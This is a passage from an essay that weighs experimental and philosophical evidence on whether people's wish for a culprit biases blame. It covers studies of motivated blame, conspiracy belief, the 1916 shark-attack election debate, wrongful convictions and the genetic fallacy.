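Malle and colleagues also argue that the classic experiments on motivated blame have simpler explanations. For example, in Alicke's study of the speeding driver who had either cocaine or a present to hide, they suggest that students took the cocaine as a sign of worse driving. Nobody knows whether the students did, because Alicke did not ask them.

In *Moral judgment as information processing*, Guglielmo (2015) draws a parallel with an American rule of evidence, Rule 404(b), which stops courts from using a person's other misdeeds as direct proof of guilt but lets them use those misdeeds as evidence of motive, knowledge or intent. Guglielmo helped to devise the Path Model, so he is not a neutral reviewer. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because inferring that a man with cocaine is reckless, and so was probably driving recklessly, is the kind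 of inference from character to conduct that the rule forbids. Still, courts can have good reasons to exclude evidence that has some value, such as the risk that jurors might give it too much weight. The students' inference could therefore be legally improper even if the cocaine slightly raises the probability that the driver was careless.

The phrase "the cause" offers another defence of the students. A crash has many causes, including the presence of the other car, and would not have happened if any one of them had been missing. Someone who calls one of them "the cause" is choosing among real causes. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued in 2009 that people tend to choose whatever departed from a norm, and that this is sensible because it is usually the thing most worth changing. For example, nobody blames oxygen for a warehouse fire, but people would name it as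 the cause of a fire in a laboratory that should have kept oxygen out.

In Knobe's best-known experiment, a company chairman starts a programme to make money and says he does not care at all that it will also harm the environment. In that version, 82% of participants said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and he cared just as little, 77% said he did *not* help it intentionally. Guglielmo attributes this difference to people's expectation that others will avoid doing harm, which makes indifference to harm more revealing than indifference to a benefit, rather than to the wish to condemn that it seems to show. When researchers made the chairman more reluctant in the harm version and more welcoming in the help version, participants judged the two acts equally intentional.

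In another version, the chairman's programme had the side effect of either breaking a Nazi law or complying with it. Participants called the side effect intentional 81% of the time when the programme broke the law and 30% of the time when it complied. Few participants can have wanted to blame him for defying the Nazis. Participants seem to have reasoned that breaking a rule takes more resolve than following one.

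Anger does not explain the chairman result either. Díaz, Viciana and Gomila (2017), in *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, measured how easily 141 people became angry, and found that those who angered more easily rated the harm as slightly less intentional. In another group of 238, they made some participants angry by having them describe something that had infuriated them, while others wrote about grocery shopping. They conclude that anger played no part in these judgements. But they also report support for an unemotional motive to blame, so people who assign blame calmly may still be biased.

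Norms explain only some of the difference between students' answers about the cocaine and the present. The driver was speeding in both stories, and in each the parcel was his reason to hurry. Perhaps some students thought that hiding drugs was the thing most worth preventing. That would make their answer to "what was the primary cause?" defensible, but it would not be evidence of how the cars came to collide. The warehouse neighbours could also mistake a judgment about what should have been prevented for evidence of what happened. If faulty wiring and a dry summer both contributed to the fire, they can reasonably call the wiring the cause, because somebody should have fixed it. But somebody's duty to fix the wiring does not make it any more probable that the wiring contributed.

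Alicke's account is harder to defend in the case of the homeowner who shot his daughter's boyfriend. Alicke concluded that people blamed the homeowner first and found faults in his conduct afterwards, but Guglielmo reports that the original study did not test that sequence statistically. Four later experiments with a similar story did. In all four, participants who read that the victim was the boyfriend judged the homeowner more negligent, and this judgement predicted blame, with an average correlation of 0.42. The victim's identity had a significant further effect on blame in only one experiment, and the average correlation across all four was 0.17.

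The two stories also differ in whether the homeowner was right about who was in the bedroom. When he shoots the boyfriend, he is wrong, so people can fairly ask whether he should have checked. Malle and colleagues cite experiments by Young and others in which the agent held a false belief in every version, and bad outcomes brought no more blame than neutral ones. They also point out that some studies included a group who learned nothing about the victim. Compared with that group, participants who read about the boyfriend did not blame the homeowner significantly more, while those who read about the criminal blamed him less. This looks like leniency towards a man who shot a criminal, and dislike of the criminal could explain it. Bias therefore remains possible, though not a bias towards finding a culprit.

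Some of the evidence fits either view. In a study by Nadler and McDonnell, oxygen tanks explode in a man's garden shed and kill a teenager. Participants blamed him most if he was a football coach illegally giving oxygen to his players, less if he delivered it to patients for a living, and least if he kept it for a daughter with a lung disease. The *Model Penal Code* also takes account of why a person ran a risk, so these participants may only have been judging fault as the law does. Nadler later varied the offender's character in the same way and found that it affected blame when each participant saw one version, but not when participants saw both. She thinks people correct for a bias once they notice it. Malle and colleagues think the comparison helped people see that character had made no difference to what happened. Either way, people would probably treat two equally careless owners, one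 with a good reputation and one with a bad reputation, more alike if they judged them together.

### Loss of control and belief in conspiracies

Rothschild and colleagues' small experiments suggested that people who feel helpless look for someone to blame. Similar research on conspiracy theories is much larger. A conspiracy theory says that a group secretly and deliberately caused an event, so it is an extreme example of an explanation that assigns blame.

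The founding result comes from six experiments that Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reported in *Science* in 2008. People who lacked control saw more patterns that were not there, such as images in visual noise and false correlations in stock-market information, and were more likely to suspect conspiracies. The effect shrank when participants first affirmed their own values, which Whitson and Galinsky took as a sign that a motive was responsible.

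Later experiments have mostly failed to find that feeling a lack of control makes people believe in conspiracies. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, ran six online studies that tried to change how much control people felt they had. None of the attempts affected belief in conspiracy theories. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, pooled published and unpublished studies and found an overall effect of −0.05 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The choice of comparison group made no difference.

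Yet Stojanov and colleagues did find, as others had, that people who feel less in control of their lives believe more conspiracy theories. Believing that hidden groups run the world could make people feel powerless. Something else, such as a corrupt employer or government, could also cause both, in which case some of the suspicion would be well founded. The laboratory methods may also be too weak. Remembering a time when one felt helpless is mild compared with losing a house, so the null results are weak evidence about people who have just lost theirs.

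A larger and more recent meta-analysis gives more support to the motivational view. *Reasons to believe* (2025) combined 279 studies with 137,406 participants and examined three classes of motive. Existential motives, such as the wish to feel safe and in control, and social motives each had an average correlation of 0.16 with conspiracy belief. For epistemic motives, such as the wish to understand, the average was 0.14. The relationships were weaker in experiments but still significant, and they varied a good deal between studies.

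The two meta-analyses can both be right, because existential motives include more than a lack of control. But a correlation of 0.16 accounts for under 3% of the variation in belief between people, and most of the research behind it did not manipulate motives. The experiments on loss of control give little reason to think that a brief feeling of helplessness makes people believe in a hidden culprit. Rothschild and colleagues measured blame for a familiar industry rather than belief in a plot, so these results do not refute theirs, but they do make effects of two standard deviations look even less likely.

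### Whether voters blamed Woodrow Wilson for shark attacks

Elections offer a test outside the laboratory. In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Spalding (2026), in *Did Deadly Shark Attacks Influence The 1916 Presidential Election?*, reports that the number of beachgoers fell by three-quarters in some places and that resort towns lost millions of dollars. President Wilson stood for re-election that November.

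Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, defend their 2002 claim that voters on the New Jersey shore punished Wilson for the shark attacks of 1916. They compare the four counties that depended on beach tourism with the rest of the state, adjusting for each county's 1912 vote, and estimate that the attacks lowered Wilson's vote share in the beach counties by about 3 percentage points. They call this "blind retrospection", meaning that voters in pain punish whoever is in office, even for events that no president controls.

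Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, gathered data on all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. Their main estimate was that an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, too little to distinguish from zero. They ran ten such analyses, and only one result was significant. If sharks had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the ten would be significant about 40% of the time.

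Achen and Bartels reply that they never claimed shark attacks in general affect elections. Unlike a typical attack, the 1916 attacks ruined a holiday season and led people to explicitly blame Wilson for failing to deal with them. In two other historical cases they had studied, people suffered but did not explicitly blame the incumbents, and voters did not punish the incumbents.

The two sides also disagree about New Jersey itself. Achen and Bartels leave out Essex County because its Democratic boss had turned against Wilson before the 1912 election, making that year's vote a poor baseline. Fowler and Hall count this among several debatable choices that together make the effect look firmer than it is. Including Essex makes the estimate less precise, though Achen and Bartels say it remains statistically significant. Counting every coastal county as a beach county shrinks the effect by a third,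 but that group includes Hudson County, whose shore was docks and warehouses. Fowler and Hall also object that 1912 was an odd year for comparison because it had three major candidates. Achen and Bartels answer that Wilson won almost the same share of New Jersey's vote in 1912 and 1916.

Fowler and Hall's most damaging test compared coastal with inland counties nearly 600 times, using elections in states where there had been no shark attacks. The gap was as large as New Jersey's in 32% of cases and statistically significant in 27%, when a sound method should give about 5%. Achen and Bartels object that coastal and inland counties differ for many well-known reasons, and that finding other influences on elections does not prove that sharks had none. That is true, but their evidence is still weaker than it first appeared. Even if punishing Wilson was certain to produce a gap of this size, the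 gap would be only about three times as probable as it would have been without sharks. If half of the 32% were gaps in the president's favour, the ratio would be about six. New Jersey's voting may also have been steadier than other states', which would raise the ratio further. On these figures, the 1916 vote is modest evidence that voters punished Wilson for the attacks, and someone who thought this improbable beforehand should still doubt it.

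*Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) returns to the 1916 election and notes that recent studies still disagree about whether voters punish politicians for irrelevant events.

Even a real effect would not prove that voters wanted a culprit. Fowler and Hall mention the argument that a disaster can give reasonable voters information about how well a president prepares for and responds to the unexpected. Achen and Bartels think that voters' pain affects elections only when politicians or groups turn it into a political complaint, not that suffering voters invent culprits by themselves. The warehouse neighbours might likewise have grieved without accusing anyone until somebody mentioned the owner.

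### Errors that need no motive

People can also be too ready to blame for reasons unrelated to what they want. One is hindsight, because people who know that something happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked some participants whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. They told others that the city had not taken the precautions and that a flood had followed, and a majority of this group judged the city negligent.

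The participants had nothing to gain from blaming the city. They had failed to set aside what they knew about the outcome. This error mainly affects judgments about whether a person should have known of the danger. After the warehouse fire, the inspectors' notice looks like a clear warning, but it may have been one of forty they sent that month, the others for buildings that are still standing.

Another error is to assume that an action was intentional. Evelyn Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, asked adults whether people had done various things on purpose. The adults said yes more often when they had to answer quickly. She suggests that people see an action as intentional by default and need time and effort to see it as an accident. The default cannot apply to everything, since most people thought Eric broke Monica's arm by accident.

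People also expect large effects to have large causes. Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques found in 1979 that people thought a conspiracy more likely when a gunman killed a president than when he shot and missed. They also found that people expected conspiracies to succeed more often than lone gunmen, so the judgement need not be a mistake or come from wanting an explanation as grand as the event. If conspirators kill their target 60% of the time and lone gunmen 30%, the president's death has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of a conspiracy, and people are right to count it as evidence. They go wrong if they give it more weight than that, or apply the same rule to an epidemic or an engine failure, where a small cause can easily have enormous effects.

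An insurance investigator with no stake in the warehouse could make all these mistakes, so evidence that the neighbours blame too readily is not by itself evidence that they want to blame.

### How strong the motive is

The experiments support the view that a motive to blame exists but is usually weak. The sepsis study by Hafer and colleagues is still the hardest result for the information view to explain, but even there the motive moved ratings by half a point or less on a seven-point scale. Bad outcomes also increase blame only slightly, and some of that increase is reasonable inference. According to Malle and colleagues, Robbennolt's meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.17 between outcome severity and blame. In one set of studies, information about the offender's state of mind explained six times as much of the variation in blame as the outcome did.

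The motive is probably stronger in some people and situations than in others. Bias appeared when people judged outsiders, and Alicke's results suggest that it grows when the evidence is unclear. The psychologist Philip Tetlock describes a "prosecutorial mind-set" that makes people harsher, and links it to authoritarian attitudes, moral outrage and a belief that criminals are going unpunished. But almost all the participants in this research were onlookers reading about strangers. There is little evidence about bereaved relatives, or officials who fear they will be blamed if no one else is, and their motive could be much stronger than any researchers have measured.

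If people want a culprit, finding one should satisfy them, as knowing who had killed someone seems to have satisfied the Azande. But in an experiment by Ames and Fiske, participants thought that a man had done more damage when he acted on purpose than when he did the same thing by accident, and they still thought so after learning that he had been caught. Malle and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants were making a judgement rather than satisfying a wish.

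They also propose a way to tell the two views apart. If people have a general wish to blame, it should affect every part of the judgement, so they should think a dislikeable man did more to cause the harm, acted more deliberately and was more able to prevent it. If people are drawing inferences, each fact should affect only the parts it is relevant to. Learning that he is physically strong might change judgements about what he caused, and learning that he is kind might change judgements about his motives. Nadler's studies offer tentative evidence for the second pattern, since an offender's character changed what people thought about his state of mind but not what they thought he had caused.

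A more decisive experiment would use cases with a known right answer. Suppose a participant loses money, and everybody knows that half of such losses come from another player's carelessness and half from a computer's random draw. Participants then see a signal that identifies the cause correctly 70% of the time. The correct credence that the other player was careless is 0.7 if the signal indicates carelessness and 0.3 if it indicates the random draw. A coin toss decides who bears the loss and who watches, so bearing it is no evidence about the cause, and the researchers pay everyone for accuracy.

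If people assign blame based only on the evidence, the losers and the watchers should give the same answers, and errors that don't depend on a motive should affect both groups equally. If losing money makes people want a culprit, and that wish affects what they believe, the losers should give higher answers after either signal. The size of the gap would measure the strength of the motive. If the losers averaged 0.8 and the watchers 0.7, for example, the wish would have multiplied the odds by about 1.7. The researchers could then measure how much the gap grows when the other player belongs to a rival group, or when participants choose which further signals to see.

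## The case for extra scepticism about explanations that assign blame

If people sometimes believe in a culprit because they want one, their belief is a poorer guide to what happened than it would otherwise be. The argument for extra scepticism builds on this point. At its strongest, it runs:

1. After a harm, many people want to believe that somebody was at fault.
2. People who want to believe something tend to look for evidence in its favour and to overrate the evidence they find.
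3. Explanations that assign blame therefore tend to seem more convincing than they should, and to win more believers.
4. Anyone who learns that a claim probably seems more convincing than it should ought to have less confidence in it.
5. People should therefore give these explanations less credence than they would if they took their own conviction, or other people's, at face value.

The five steps support only lowering our credence in an accusation, and only slightly if the motive is as weak as most of the experiments on blame suggest. Concluding that an accusation is false because people want to believe it would be the genetic fallacy, which treats the origin of a belief as if it settled whether the belief is true. Philosophers have argued mainly about the fourth step.

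### Beliefs that suit the believer

Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, defends that step for a person's own beliefs. He imagines a billionaire who has studied the arguments about tax and concluded that income tax is theft, and a judge who sincerely tries to follow the plain meaning of the law but whose rulings always match her politics. Both have sophisticated arguments and think they have followed the evidence.

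Worsnip argues that the convenience of such a belief is some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it. Motivated reasoning is common, and it tends to produce convenient beliefs. If the billionaire reasoned without bias, it is a coincidence that his view suits him. Coincidences happen, but they are harder to accept when they form a pattern, as with the judge. Similarly, a neighbour who blames the owner for the warehouse fire has more reason to doubt himself if he also blamed the council for a flood and the power company for a blackout than if he thought the flood was bad luck.

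Worsnip also counts a belief as convenient if it is merely comfortable to hold, so his argument also applies to neighbours who would rather the owner were innocent.

Evidence that a belief comes from motivated reasoning is some evidence that the belief is irrational, because people who reason this way usually give too much weight to what favours their view and too little to what counts against it. Worsnip allows for exceptions. Someone may search one-sidedly but judge what they find fairly, or may want to believe the side that happens to have the better arguments. But people can't tell by introspection whether they are an exception, so evidence of motivated reasoning should still worry them.

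Worsnip holds that people who get evidence that one of their beliefs is irrational should become less confident in it. Such evidence is called higher-order because it concerns how well someone has reasoned rather than the event itself. His opponents think that only the evidence about the event matters. They would say the neighbours should go on blaming the owner if the fine and the charred wiring strongly support doing so, and stop if they don't, whatever the neighbours' motives.

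The philosopher Eyal Tal has turned this into a dilemma. A warning that a belief is irrational is misleading if the belief is rational, and superfluous if it is irrational, since the believer should already have given it up. Tal concludes that people should ignore such warnings.

Worsnip replies that a warning is superfluous only for somebody who has already noticed the mistake. A neighbour who has given the fine too much weight doesn't know it, and the warning may be the only thing that makes him consider the possibility. Another philosopher, Roger White, suggests that people in this position should just re-examine the evidence. Worsnip points out that the wish that biased the first examination would probably bias the second.

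This reply seems right, at least for people who know that they are fallible. Worsnip also argues, more controversially, that whether a rule of reasoning is correct depends partly on the purposes we want such rules to serve, and that people with suspicious beliefs could too easily exploit a rule that ignored motives. But an owner who really had neglected the wiring could exploit Worsnip's own rule, by dismissing every accuser with the remark that people always want somebody to blame.

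He also does not say how far confidence should fall, and he does not think people must always give up the belief. The studies he cites to show that motivated reasoning is common are mostly about politics, health and people's opinions of themselves. Motivated reasoning has smaller and less consistent effects on blame, so a convenient accusation is weaker evidence of bias than the billionaire's convenient views on tax.

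The argument also applies to people who reject an accusation. White asks why it should matter whether a disagreement is random or follows people's interests. Worsnip answers that when it follows their interests, both sides have probably reasoned badly. If the families of the dead blame the warehouse owner while other landlords call the fire an accident, an outsider has reason to trust both opinions less.

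### Good evidence, badly used

Carter and McKenna, in *Skepticism Motivated*, argue that motivated reasoning can leave a belief unjustified even when it is true and the believer has excellent evidence for it. They rely on a distinction between having good reasons for a belief and properly basing the belief on them. In Jennifer Lackey's example, a racist juror hears compelling testimony that the defendant is guilty, but believes he is guilty only because of his ethnicity. The juror's belief is therefore not based on the good reasons he has for it.

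Carter and McKenna think that people can also reason badly from good evidence. They describe a mapmaking enthusiast, Rae, who trusts only French cartographers. She ignores three pieces of evidence in an Italian's work, then accepts the same three when she finds them in a Frenchman's. Her conclusion rests on good evidence, but she accepted that evidence because of the author's nationality. They make the same point about Tim, a student who accepts sound climate science only because everyone around him approves of it. In a household that dismissed climate science, he would have dismissed it too.

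A neighbour of the warehouse could be like Rae. Suppose he cites the inspectors' fine as evidence against the owner, but would have called the same inspectors incompetent if they had passed the wiring. On Carter and McKenna's view, he isn't justified in blaming the owner, even if the owner is guilty and the fine is good evidence of it.

They then consider Diane, who does not reason this way but has read the research on motivated reasoning and cannot rule out that she does. They think her belief might lose its justification too, but only on certain theories of justification, and they don't commit to any of them. They concede that real people's reasons are more complicated than those in their highly simplified examples.

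Even if Carter and McKenna are right about Rae and Tim, an unjustified belief can still be probable. The climate is warming whatever Tim's reasons for thinking so, and the fine is equally good evidence against the owner however the neighbour has treated it. An outsider who can read the inspectors' report has no reason to trust it less because of the neighbour. For outsiders, the argument matters mainly when they can't see the evidence and have to rely on the neighbour's judgement of it.

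How much we should rely on someone's judgement depends partly on who they are. General knowledge may offer little protection from bias. Carter and McKenna cite research by Taber and Lodge in which people who knew more about politics were more likely to rate arguments according to their existing views. But they also cite evidence that payment for correct answers can reduce motivated reasoning, and that experts may avoid it when judging questions in their own field. If so, we should be less sceptical of a fire investigator's opinion of the wiring than of a well-read neighbour's.

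### Explanations that feel too clear

An explanation can be attractive for reasons other than a wish to blame. Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, argues that people treat the feeling of having understood something as a signal to stop thinking about it. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need a rough way to decide when they have thought enough. They keep thinking while they feel confused and move on once the matter seems clear.

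We can feel that we understand something when we don't. When we really understand something, we can easily sort its parts, see how they connect, explain new cases and tell other people about it. Someone who wants to mislead us can offer a system of thought that gives us the same sense of ease. They even have an advantage over an honest investigator, because they can design their account to be satisfying without worrying about accuracy.

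Blame often makes an account clearer. Once the neighbours decide that the warehouse owner is a greedy man who cuts corners, they can explain the wiring, the fine, the broken lift and last winter's heating failure in one sentence. The true explanation might involve several unrelated things, such as a gnawed cable, a damp night and a tenant's heater. It would be harder to remember and less satisfying to repeat.

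Nguyen offers his view as a plausible hypothesis and thinks clarity is only one of the signals people use. He doesn't think people who fall for false clarity are merely lazy or irrational, since everyone needs shortcuts. His argument therefore differs from one about motives. The neighbours might accept the story about the greedy owner because it is tidy, even if they have no wish to blame him.

True explanations often feel clear too. The feeling of clarity should lower our credence in an explanation only if false explanations produce it more often than true ones do, and it is hard to know whether they do. A safer conclusion is that clarity is a poor reason to stop investigating. Investigators who think the fine explains everything should still examine the tenant's heater.

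### Theories that somebody manufactured

People also hear accusations that many others have already repeated, and may know more about where these came from than about whether they are true. Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2023), in *Genealogical undermining for conspiracy theories*, argues that a conspiracy theory loses its support if it was produced without regard for truth. His main examples are theories that conspirators themselves produced. Antisemites fabricated the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, supposedly the record of a meeting at which Jewish leaders plotted to rule the world. The FBI spread false rumours that members of the Black Panthers were informants, to weaken the movement.

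He also discusses the business of opposing vaccines. Campaigners against online misinformation estimated that 22 anti-vaccine organisations took in about $36 million a year, and traced over 65% of anti-vaccine content to a small group of promoters. These promoters repackage the same few claims for different audiences, so the apparent agreement among many independent groups is largely the work of a few people.

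Stamatiadis-Bréhier thinks it is often easier to investigate a theory's origin than its content. Some conspiracy theories contain so many claims that checking them all would take years and much expertise. Real conspirators would also hide the evidence, so a lack of direct evidence does little to show that there was no conspiracy.

Stamatiadis-Bréhier's argument gives only limited support to someone who is sceptical of explanations that assign blame in general. He avoids arguing from the psychology of believers, because rational people can believe false conspiracy theories and irrational people can believe true ones. His argument would give us a reason to disregard the story that the warehouse owner had disabled the fire alarm if a rival landlord had invented it, but not if the neighbours merely found it appealing.

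Many rumours fall somewhere in between. Suppose nobody invented the story about the alarm, but people repeated the versions that blamed the owner and forgot the others. What an outsider heard would then depend partly on what people liked to repeat. Stamatiadis-Bréhier defines a bad origin as a set of processes that tend to work without regard for truth. That might cover selective repetition, and he mentions echo chambers as a possible example. But people who assign blame usually have some regard for truth. In Alicke's poisoning experiment, the coroner's findings affected judgements about the cause of death far more than the poisoner's intention did. Knowing that people wanted a culprit is therefore a weaker reason to disregard a rumour than having proof that somebody made it up.

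Even that proof would only remove one reason for blaming the owner. Our credence would return to what the other evidence supports, and the alarm might still have been broken. A guilty owner could even pay a notorious crank to accuse him, so that nobody would take the accusation seriously. Stamatiadis-Bréhier accepts that people can discredit a true theory in this way, but he thinks it takes considerable effort and that anyone who alleges it should produce evidence.

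### Whether suspicion is evidence

In *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, Dentith (2022) distinguishes weak from strong suspicion. Weak suspicion arises when a theory has some feature we associate with bad theories. For example, it may have circulated for years without gaining evidence, or resemble earlier theories that proved unfounded, like the claim after every mass shooting that the government staged it. Strong suspicion requires an investigation that gives us grounds for thinking the theory unwarranted or false.

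According to Dentith, weak suspicion only helps people decide what to investigate first when time is short, and doesn't show that a theory is false. Dentith suggests that many journalists probably once saw Woodward and Bernstein's reporting on Watergate as a poorly supported conspiracy theory. A theory that resembles a discredited one can also rest on new evidence, which somebody has to assess case by case. On this view, the neighbours' wish for a culprit might be a reason to investigate other matters before the owner's conduct, but not a reason to think him innocent.

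Stamatiadis-Bréhier agrees that a mere resemblance justifies only weak suspicion, but replies that investigating a theory's origin can justify stronger suspicion because it shows how the theory arose. If two theories make the same claim but only one came from a source with no regard for truth, only that one deserves strong suspicion. His example is the "Climategate" theory that climate scientists at the University of East Anglia conspired to exaggerate global warming. On his account, hackers stole the scientists' emails, then selected and misrepresented them to make climate change look like a hoax, and political groups spread this story.

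His reply works for manufactured theories, but Dentith's distinction is less sharp than it looks. Dentith allows that a theory with two or more suspicious features is very unlikely to be warranted. It would be surprising if two features were strong evidence against a theory together but each was no evidence alone. And when it is sensible to put off investigating a theory, the reason is usually that the theory seems less likely to be true. Weak suspicion should therefore lower our credence a little.

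People want a culprit after almost every disaster, whether or not anybody was at fault, so this wish is a particularly weak reason to doubt an accusation. It can't help us tell true accusations from false ones unless it is stronger in some cases than in others. At most, it is a reason to be more cautious about accusations in general than about explanations that nobody wants to believe.

### Overrating character and intention

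The philosopher Steve Clarke thinks conspiracy theorists commit the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining what people do by their character and intentions when their circumstances would explain it better. His criticism does not depend on what conspiracy theorists want. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked participants to read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Participants tended to think the writers held the views they had expressed, even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side.

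The warehouse neighbours could make the same mistake. They might say the owner didn't fix the wiring because he is heartless, when in fact every electrician in town had a three-month waiting list.

Philosophers including David Coady and Dentith have criticised this sort of argument. One answer is that the alternative to a conspiracy theory may also appeal to character and intention. The official explanation of President Kennedy's assassination is that Lee Harvey Oswald decided to kill him, so someone worried about the fundamental attribution error has no special reason to prefer it to a conspiracy theory. Another answer is that a conspiracy theory can appeal to circumstances, as when officials cover up a mistake because they would lose their jobs if it came out.

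The psychological evidence is also mixed. In 2006 Malle pooled 173 studies of a closely related idea, that people explain their own actions by circumstances and other people's by character. He found almost no difference on average. But the expected difference did appear for negative events, which are the ones people blame each other for.

Clarke's charge is therefore worth taking seriously for only part of an explanation that assigns blame, because the error concerns why somebody acted, not whether anybody did. It gives us reason to doubt that the owner was malicious or had no excuse, since those claims depend on his state of mind and circumstances, but much less reason to doubt that the wiring started the fire.

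### Convictions for crimes that never happened

Courts sometimes blame people for crimes that never happened. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 147 people whom American authorities cleared in 2024 after wrongful convictions. In 51 of these cases (35%), no crime had taken place. Harold Levy's *April 14* (2026) quotes the latest available figures, for 2025, as 31 of 97 cases (32%). The supposed crime may have been an accident, a suicide or an act of self-defence, or somebody may have made it up.

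Patience Frazier, who was among those cleared in 2025, had pleaded guilty to manslaughter in Nevada after prosecutors accused her of taking drugs to end her pregnancy. Experts later testified that nobody could say whether the baby had shown signs of life after birth, and that no evidence linked anything Frazier had done to a stillbirth. The judge who dismissed the case said people had portrayed Frazier as "an antichrist".

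Her case is the kind a sceptic about blame would expect, but many of the others are not. Seventeen of the people cleared in 2024 had been convicted because of misconduct by one narcotics officer in Houston, and they could account for up to a third of that year's no-crime cases. An officer who invents a drug offence is not trying to make sense of a tragedy. The National Registry of Exonerations also found perjury or false accusation in 72% of all the 2024 cases and official misconduct in 71%. Some of the people who lied may have believed the defendant was guilty, but these figures are evidence of deception rather than of a widespread wish for a culprit.

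### The nurse Lucia de Berk

In September 2001 a baby died at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. Colleagues of the nurse Lucia de Berk had noticed how often she was present when patients died or needed resuscitation. The hospital went back through its records and reclassified as suspicious several deaths that doctors had thought natural. In 2003 a court convicted de Berk of four murders and three attempted murders, and sentenced her to life in prison. The next year an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders.

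An expert had calculated that the chance of de Berk being on duty for so many incidents by coincidence was 1 in 342 million. He had multiplied probabilities from three wards, which exaggerates how unusual the results are, and had assumed that all nurses were equally likely to experience an incident on a shift. Richard Gill and other statisticians later made more realistic assumptions and put the chance that an innocent nurse would have such a run of incidents at about 1 in 25. Deaths on the children's ward had also fallen, from seven in the three years before de Berk arrived to six in the three years she worked there.

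The appeal court said it relied on medical evidence rather than statistics, in particular on signs that the baby had received a fatal dose of the heart drug digoxin. Experts who re-examined this evidence found that the baby could have died naturally. The Dutch Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008, and a court in Arnhem acquitted de Berk in 2010.

In this case, people found a culprit for events that could be explained without one. The evidence was also unclear, which is when Alicke expects a wish to blame to influence people most. Once the hospital had a suspect, a death could look suspicious because she had been there, and the number of suspicious deaths then became evidence against her. But people can reason in this circular way without wanting anyone to be guilty. Bad statistics and a misread toxicology result might have led to her conviction even if everyone involved had hoped she was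 innocent.

### Why exonerations cannot give an error rate

The American figures cover only the false convictions that somebody discovered, and some are easier to discover than others. They therefore don't show that a third of all false convictions, let alone a third of all convictions, are for crimes that never happened. Suppose that courts wrongly convict 200 people, and that in 100 of these cases there was no crime. If investigators uncover 10% of the no-crime cases and 20% of the rest, they will clear 30 people, 10 of them in no-crime cases. No-crime cases will then make up a third of the discovered mistakes, although they make up half of all the mistakes. If no-crime cases were easier to uncover than the rest, the figures would exaggerate how common they are.

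Either could be true. DNA can prove a prisoner innocent by identifying the real murderer, but it can't do that when there was no murder. On the other hand, discovering that a police officer was corrupt can clear dozens of people at once.

The exoneration figures depend heavily on which cases investigators choose to examine. Innocence organisations or special units in prosecutors' offices took part in 63% of the exonerations in 2024. Murder cases make up 39% of the Registry's exonerations since 1989, far more than their share of convictions, partly because people work harder to overturn long sentences. The totals also change as the Registry learns of more cases. A year later, its count for 2024 had risen from 147 to 158.

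In 2014, Samuel Gross and colleagues came closer to finding an error rate by studying death sentences, which lawyers examine unusually carefully while the prisoner may still be executed. They estimated that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death by American courts are innocent. We can't safely apply that figure to convictions for burglary or fraud, still less to rumours about a warehouse owner, which no jury has tested.

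Even a reliable rate of false blame would not show that people are biased towards blame, rather than just fallible. We would also need to know how often they blame nobody when somebody was at fault, and no registry counts those mistakes. A public inquiry found that the English doctor Harold Shipman murdered about 215 of his patients over more than 20 years, and for most of that time almost everyone thought that they had died naturally.

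## The case against counting the motive

Critics of extra scepticism think the neighbours' wish for a culprit should play little or no part in judging whether the warehouse owner was at fault. They argue that the wish doesn't make the accusation false, and that showing the neighbours reasoned badly reveals nothing about the fire. They add that people allege bias too freely, and that those who deny fault have motives too.

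### Whether a belief's origin bears on its truth

C. S. Lewis coined the word Bulverism for dismissing a view by explaining why somebody holds it. In a passage quoted by a reader of Worldview Bulletin, Lewis imagines five-year-old Ezekiel Bulver hearing his father maintain, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that nobody needs to refute an opponent, only to assume that he is wrong and explain his error.

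Lewis compared testing a belief to checking a sum. Suppose a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, somebody has to go through the figures, because studying his psychology can't settle it. It is worth asking whether he wanted to be rich only if the figures turn out wrong. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) quotes, Lewis complains that the modern method is to skip the figures and study the psychology instead.

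Lewis did not deny that beliefs have causes. A comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his view that a reason is a special kind of cause, and that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons for their beliefs but see only causes behind other people's. The owner's lawyer would say nothing about the wiring by telling the neighbours that they only want someone to blame.

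The comparison with a bank balance is flawed because anyone can redo a sum. If a man who says he has a large balance asks for a loan but refuses to show his accounts, the lender has only his word, so whether he is an optimist matters a good deal in deciding whether to believe him.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, argues that people commit this fallacy when a belief has other support and they treat its origin as settling the issue. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but experiments have since confirmed it so thoroughly that the dream no longer matters. The origin does matter when it is all people have to go on. They trust a move that the chess computer Deep Blue recommends because they know how the program searches for moves and cannot search through all the possibilities themselves. Without clear evidence, he thinks, people should distrust those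 who have untrustworthy motives and can offer no argument beyond their own authority.

He also warns that people who reject a source tend to keep the beliefs they got from it, because they have since found support for them everywhere. Suppose the neighbours first heard that the owner was a crook from a man they now know to be a liar. They should doubt whatever they then inferred about the locked exit and the missing alarm, and be very suspicious if all of it still seems right. But they should not conclude that the owner is honest, since a liar's accusation isn't evidence of innocence.

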